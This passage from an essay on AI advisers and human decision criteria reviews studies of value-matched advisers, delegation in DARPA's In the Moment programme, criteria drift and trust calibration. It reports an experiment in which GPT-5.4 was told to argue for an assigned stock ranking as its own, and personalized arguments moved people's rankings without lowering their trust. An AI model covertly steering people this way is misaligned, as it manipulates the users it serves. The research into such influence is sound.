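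The refusals are easier to interpret, because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks. Refusal rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to 38% when it would act. The 27% refusal rate for drafting is less comparable because the tasks were different. People with strong priorities also refused more often. The third of participants whose values differed most in strength refused all advisers in 17% of consulting choices and 41% of drafting choices, compared with 5% and 16% for the third whose values differed least. People may therefore refuse to hand over a task even to an adviser that knows their values precisely.

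None of this shows which adviser helps people make better decisions. The choices were hypothetical, the dilemmas had no correct answers, and the researchers didn't record what participants would decide before and after reading the advice. In the new tasks, participants also chose an adviser without seeing what it would recommend.

### When a similar adviser disagrees

*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured people's decisions about allocating kidneys. Participants faced ethical dilemmas with no AI recommendation, with recommendations from an AI that had similar values to theirs, or with recommendations from one that had dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on decisions. But when a person and the AI disagreed, the person was more likely to switch if the AI had similar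 values.

These results are compatible because a dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. For example, if it disagrees with someone on 40 of 100 cases and changes their mind in 30% of those, it changes 12 decisions. If a similar AI disagrees on 10 cases and changes their mind in 50% of those, it changes only 5 decisions.

People may switch more often to the choice of an AI like themselves because it mostly disagrees with them on close calls, not because they defer to it more. For 10 extra square metres, the flat hunter would pay 64 euros a month and the original adviser 160, so switching to that adviser's choice could cost the flat hunter up to 96 euros a month. An adviser that values a square metre at 8 euros would pay 80, so it disagrees with the flat hunter only when the difference in rent is between 64 and 80 euros, and switching then costs at most 16 euros. A sensible person would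 switch more often with the more similar adviser, even if they trusted both equally.

Narayanan and colleagues also found that the effect came from the values displayed in the AI's recommendations, not from people perceiving the AI as similar. A label such as "this adviser shares your priorities" might therefore do little, while a series of recommendations that fit people's values could make them more willing to accept a mistaken one.

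### Delegating to a matched system

The largest effort to match decision systems to people is In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2022) planned for it to last three and a half years, starting with medical triage in small military units. Turek (2024), writing for DARPA, defines trust in broadly behavioural terms, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. According to Turek, the programme aims to develop a numerical alignment score that could show when such trust is appropriate.

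In an interview with Defence Connect, Turek described the planned test. Triage professionals would see decisions made by an algorithm matched to key human attributes, a baseline algorithm without that information, and a human professional. Without knowing which was which, they would say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Hiding the source is useful because it separates people's opinions of the decisions from their opinions of AI.

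The reported results favour matching. McVay's presentation on the programme, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports that alignment predicted trust and that alignment on several attributes predicted delegation. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that the company's matched system outperformed baseline models and earned higher trust ratings. Both accounts come from people involved in the programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

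Even a strong link between alignment and delegation would not show that the delegation was wise. A medic who tends to treat the loudest patient first may delegate willingly to a system that does the same. To test whether the decisions were good, researchers would need data on outcomes, or at least cases in which experts agree that one choice is wrong. They would also need to test other settings, because a medic's attitude to risk on a battlefield may not carry over to a computer network. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) says that the programme's second phase extends the work to cybersecurity, where decision makers balance confidentiality, integrity and availability.

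### Advice that changes the weights

The other danger is that the person's criteria move towards the system's, which can happen even if the system only supplies information. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 lay participants. In simulated government settings, they decided whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans, and some of them saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk.

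Both decisions involve more than risk. A court, for example, has to weigh the chance that a defendant will fail to return against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted, and a risk score estimates only the first. Green and Chen found that the scores changed how participants factored risk into their decisions. In the pretrial setting, the scores made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans setting, they made participants more averse to risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. These shifts counteracted the potential benefits of more accurate predictions.

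The participants weren't judges or loan officers, so professionals might react less. But the mechanism is plausible for ordinary advice too. Even without recommending anything, a listings site that showed each flat's commute in large type and mentioned floor area only in the description could lead tenants to give the commute more weight.

Seeing new cases can change people's criteria too. This is called criteria drift, a term from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine practitioners evaluating language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of failure and reinterpreted existing criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

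This drift can reflect learning, as when the flat hunter adds quiet as a criterion after hearing the trams. But it makes the AI system's influence harder to measure, because some of a person's criteria would have changed anyway.

### Three stocks and a correlation of 0.40

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested how far an AI adviser could move people's rankings in *Annie, Are You Okay?*. They asked 240 people with experience of the stock market to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to argue for that ranking as its own.

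The study measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved. With three companies, the distance is 0, 2 or 4. Participants who started further from the AI's ranking tended to move more towards it, with a correlation of 0.40.

That correlation alone isn't evidence of influence. Someone who already agrees with the AI can't move any closer, while someone at a distance of 4 can move by up to 4. Chance would therefore produce the same pattern. If half the participants drew a new ranking at random and the rest kept their old one, the correlation would be about 0.5, although the AI had influenced nobody. When Rahman and colleagues measured movement as a share of the room each person had, they found moderate evidence of no link with the starting distance. (The data were about five times as likely without a link as with one.)

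Other results do show that the AI influenced people's rankings. Only one participant ended further from the AI's ranking than they began, whereas random changes of mind would take people away from it as often as towards it. The experiment also randomly varied whether the AI tied its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, such as their job, household and income. Personalizing the arguments in this way raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, although the AI used the same evidence and sequence of arguments in both conditions. Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

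The personalized arguments changed people's rankings without detectably changing how they rated the AI's quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness. An organization that monitored only satisfaction and trust would have missed the effect. Participants who heard personalized arguments did feel more influenced (5.20 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.46), but noticing the influence evidently didn't prevent it. People whose initial rankings were further from the AI's rated its advice as less correct, but many of them still moved toward its ranking.

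This matters for any system that elicits criteria, because the information that lets an adviser follow a person's values also lets it argue more persuasively for something else. An adviser that knows the flat hunter hates small kitchens and works late could use those facts to make a good case for flat C.

The effect on the participants' criteria is less clear. Somebody who moved a company up may have started to give growth more weight, learned a fact about the company from the AI, or given in. One step in the AI's script restated its ranking in terms of current finances, long-term growth and concentration of risk, so it could have taught people new criteria. But the experiment measured rankings, confidence and willingness to invest, and didn't estimate the weights behind them. It also had no group that ranked the companies twice without talking to an AI.

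### Separating learning from drift

A better test would measure the criteria themselves and include that missing group. For the flat adviser, it could work as follows:

1. Before anyone sees the adviser, record each person's criteria, the reasons for them and their trade-off rates, estimated from choices between invented flats. Record factual beliefs separately, such as how long they think the journey from B takes.
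2. Assign people at random to search with the adviser or without it. Give both groups the same listings and the same amount of time.
3. Elicit everyone's criteria again without the adviser, using new pairs of flats of the same difficulty. Do this once soon after the search and once at least a week later.
4. Compare the average change in the two groups.
5. Show each person their old and new criteria, and ask whether they endorse each change and why.

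Suppose the average rate per square metre rises from 6.40 to 9.40 euros among people who used the adviser, and from 6.40 to 7.40 among those who didn't. Looking at flats or answering the questions twice accounts for 1 euro of the rise, and the adviser accounts for the other 2, subject to sampling error. Without the control group, the analyst would have attributed all 3 euros to the adviser.

The later measurement shows whether a change lasts. The shifts that Simon and colleagues observed faded within a week, so a change that appears only on the day of the search may be temporary. Even a temporary change can matter if the person signs a lease that day.

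The comparison shows that the adviser caused a change, but not whether the person learned something. The analyst can learn more by also randomizing the adviser's weights, much as Rahman and colleagues rotated the AI's rankings. Half the users would get an adviser that values a square metre at 16 euros, and half would get one that values it at 3 euros. Both advisers would present the same facts about the flats. If both groups' rates rise equally, the likely cause is something they share, such as better information about small flats. If each group moves towards its own adviser's rate, the adviser's weights or arguments are responsible.

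The last step, endorsement, is necessary because influence isn't always harmful. If the adviser reminds a flat hunter who works from home that they need room for a desk, the reason is the flat hunter's own and would hold without the adviser. But if the flat hunter can't explain why a square metre is now worth 12 euros to them, and doesn't want to pay that much when they see the figure, the adviser should go back to the old rate.

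Endorsement is a weak check because people readily find explanations for what they have done. An analyst could include one change that never happened to see whether the person endorses that too, and should explain this afterwards. If people endorse invented changes as often as real ones, their endorsements mean little. It may also help to ask about each change before revealing which way the adviser leans, so that people don't feel they have to defend or resist it.

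A person searching alone has no control group, but they can write down their trade-off rates before using an adviser and later answer the same kind of questions without its help. If their rate for a square metre normally varies between 5 and 8 euros, a rise to 7 is within the usual range, but a rise to 12 would need explaining. They won't be able to tell how much of that rise came from the adviser and how much from the flats they visited, but they can still decide whether to keep the new rate.

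### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Much research on AI advice tries to ensure that people rely on a system only as much as they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on this problem. They treat appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This definition works for advice on whether a skin lesion is malignant, but it is hard to apply to "rent flat C", because C is the right choice under one weighting of the criteria and the wrong one under another.

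In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this is a general problem. Trust calibration means matching people's trust in a system to how trustworthy it is. The idea comes from research on how operators of automated machinery decided when to rely on their equipment. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for "small-world" problems, where the possible states and options are known, but object to using it for "large-world" problems, their term for ill-defined decisions. Choosing among the four flats with fixed weights is a small-world problem, while a search that lasts for weeks is closer to a large-world one.

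In their example, a hiker in fog reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified, since its answer was right, but the shortest path may have been the wrong thing to look for. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

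Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind trust calibration that fail in such cases: that someone can judge whether the advice was correct, that there is a stable reference point for judging the system, and that the set of goals, options and possible consequences is fixed.

The second assumption connects their argument to drift. Suppose the flat hunter starts with a rate of 6.40 euros per square metre and, after a month with the adviser, adopts its rate of 16. By the new criteria, the adviser's recommendation of C is correct. The flat hunter trusts the adviser more and follows it more often, and a researcher who measured this trust against the current criteria would conclude that it was well calibrated. But the adviser hasn't improved; only the flat hunter's criteria have changed.

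As an alternative, Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which a system could help. At the lowest level, it helps people choose between options, such as B and C. At the middle level, it helps them choose a strategy, such as following the adviser, setting a firm limit on the commute or waiting another week for new listings. At the highest level, it helps them work out their goals, alternatives and criteria. Whether to trust the adviser is only one question at the middle level, because delegating is one strategy among several. Benk and Sokol want people and AI systems to find and discuss the uncertainty at all three levels.

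Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. They consider possible criticisms and admit that people would find this hard, because they judge decisions by their results. Most would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, however sound the reasoning behind it.

Another objection is that trust calibration only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024), for instance, define reliance using statistical decision theory, with known utilities and an optimal decision as the benchmark. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only when the decision problem is already settled. In support, they cite Hullman and colleagues (2025), who showed that many experiments on AI advice leave the decision problem underspecified. But Hullman and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that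 studies without a utility-based framework can't support rigorous claims about how well people decide and should count as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol object that this would exclude the situations that matter most.

The reply doesn't fully answer Hullman and colleagues' point that, unless someone says what would count as a better decision, a researcher can't show that a system which discusses goals and strategies is any better than one that just recommends a flat. Benk and Sokol offer a short conceptual argument and call their own hierarchy "rudimentary", so they leave open how to measure success at its upper levels. Dated records of a person's criteria and the changes they endorse would give researchers something to measure there, though a person can endorse criteria that serve them badly.

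Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant. Large-world problems usually contain small-world questions, such as how long the journey from B takes. If the adviser gets nine out of ten journey times right, the flat hunter should rely on its travel times about that much. But its record on journeys gives them no reason to accept its price for a square metre.
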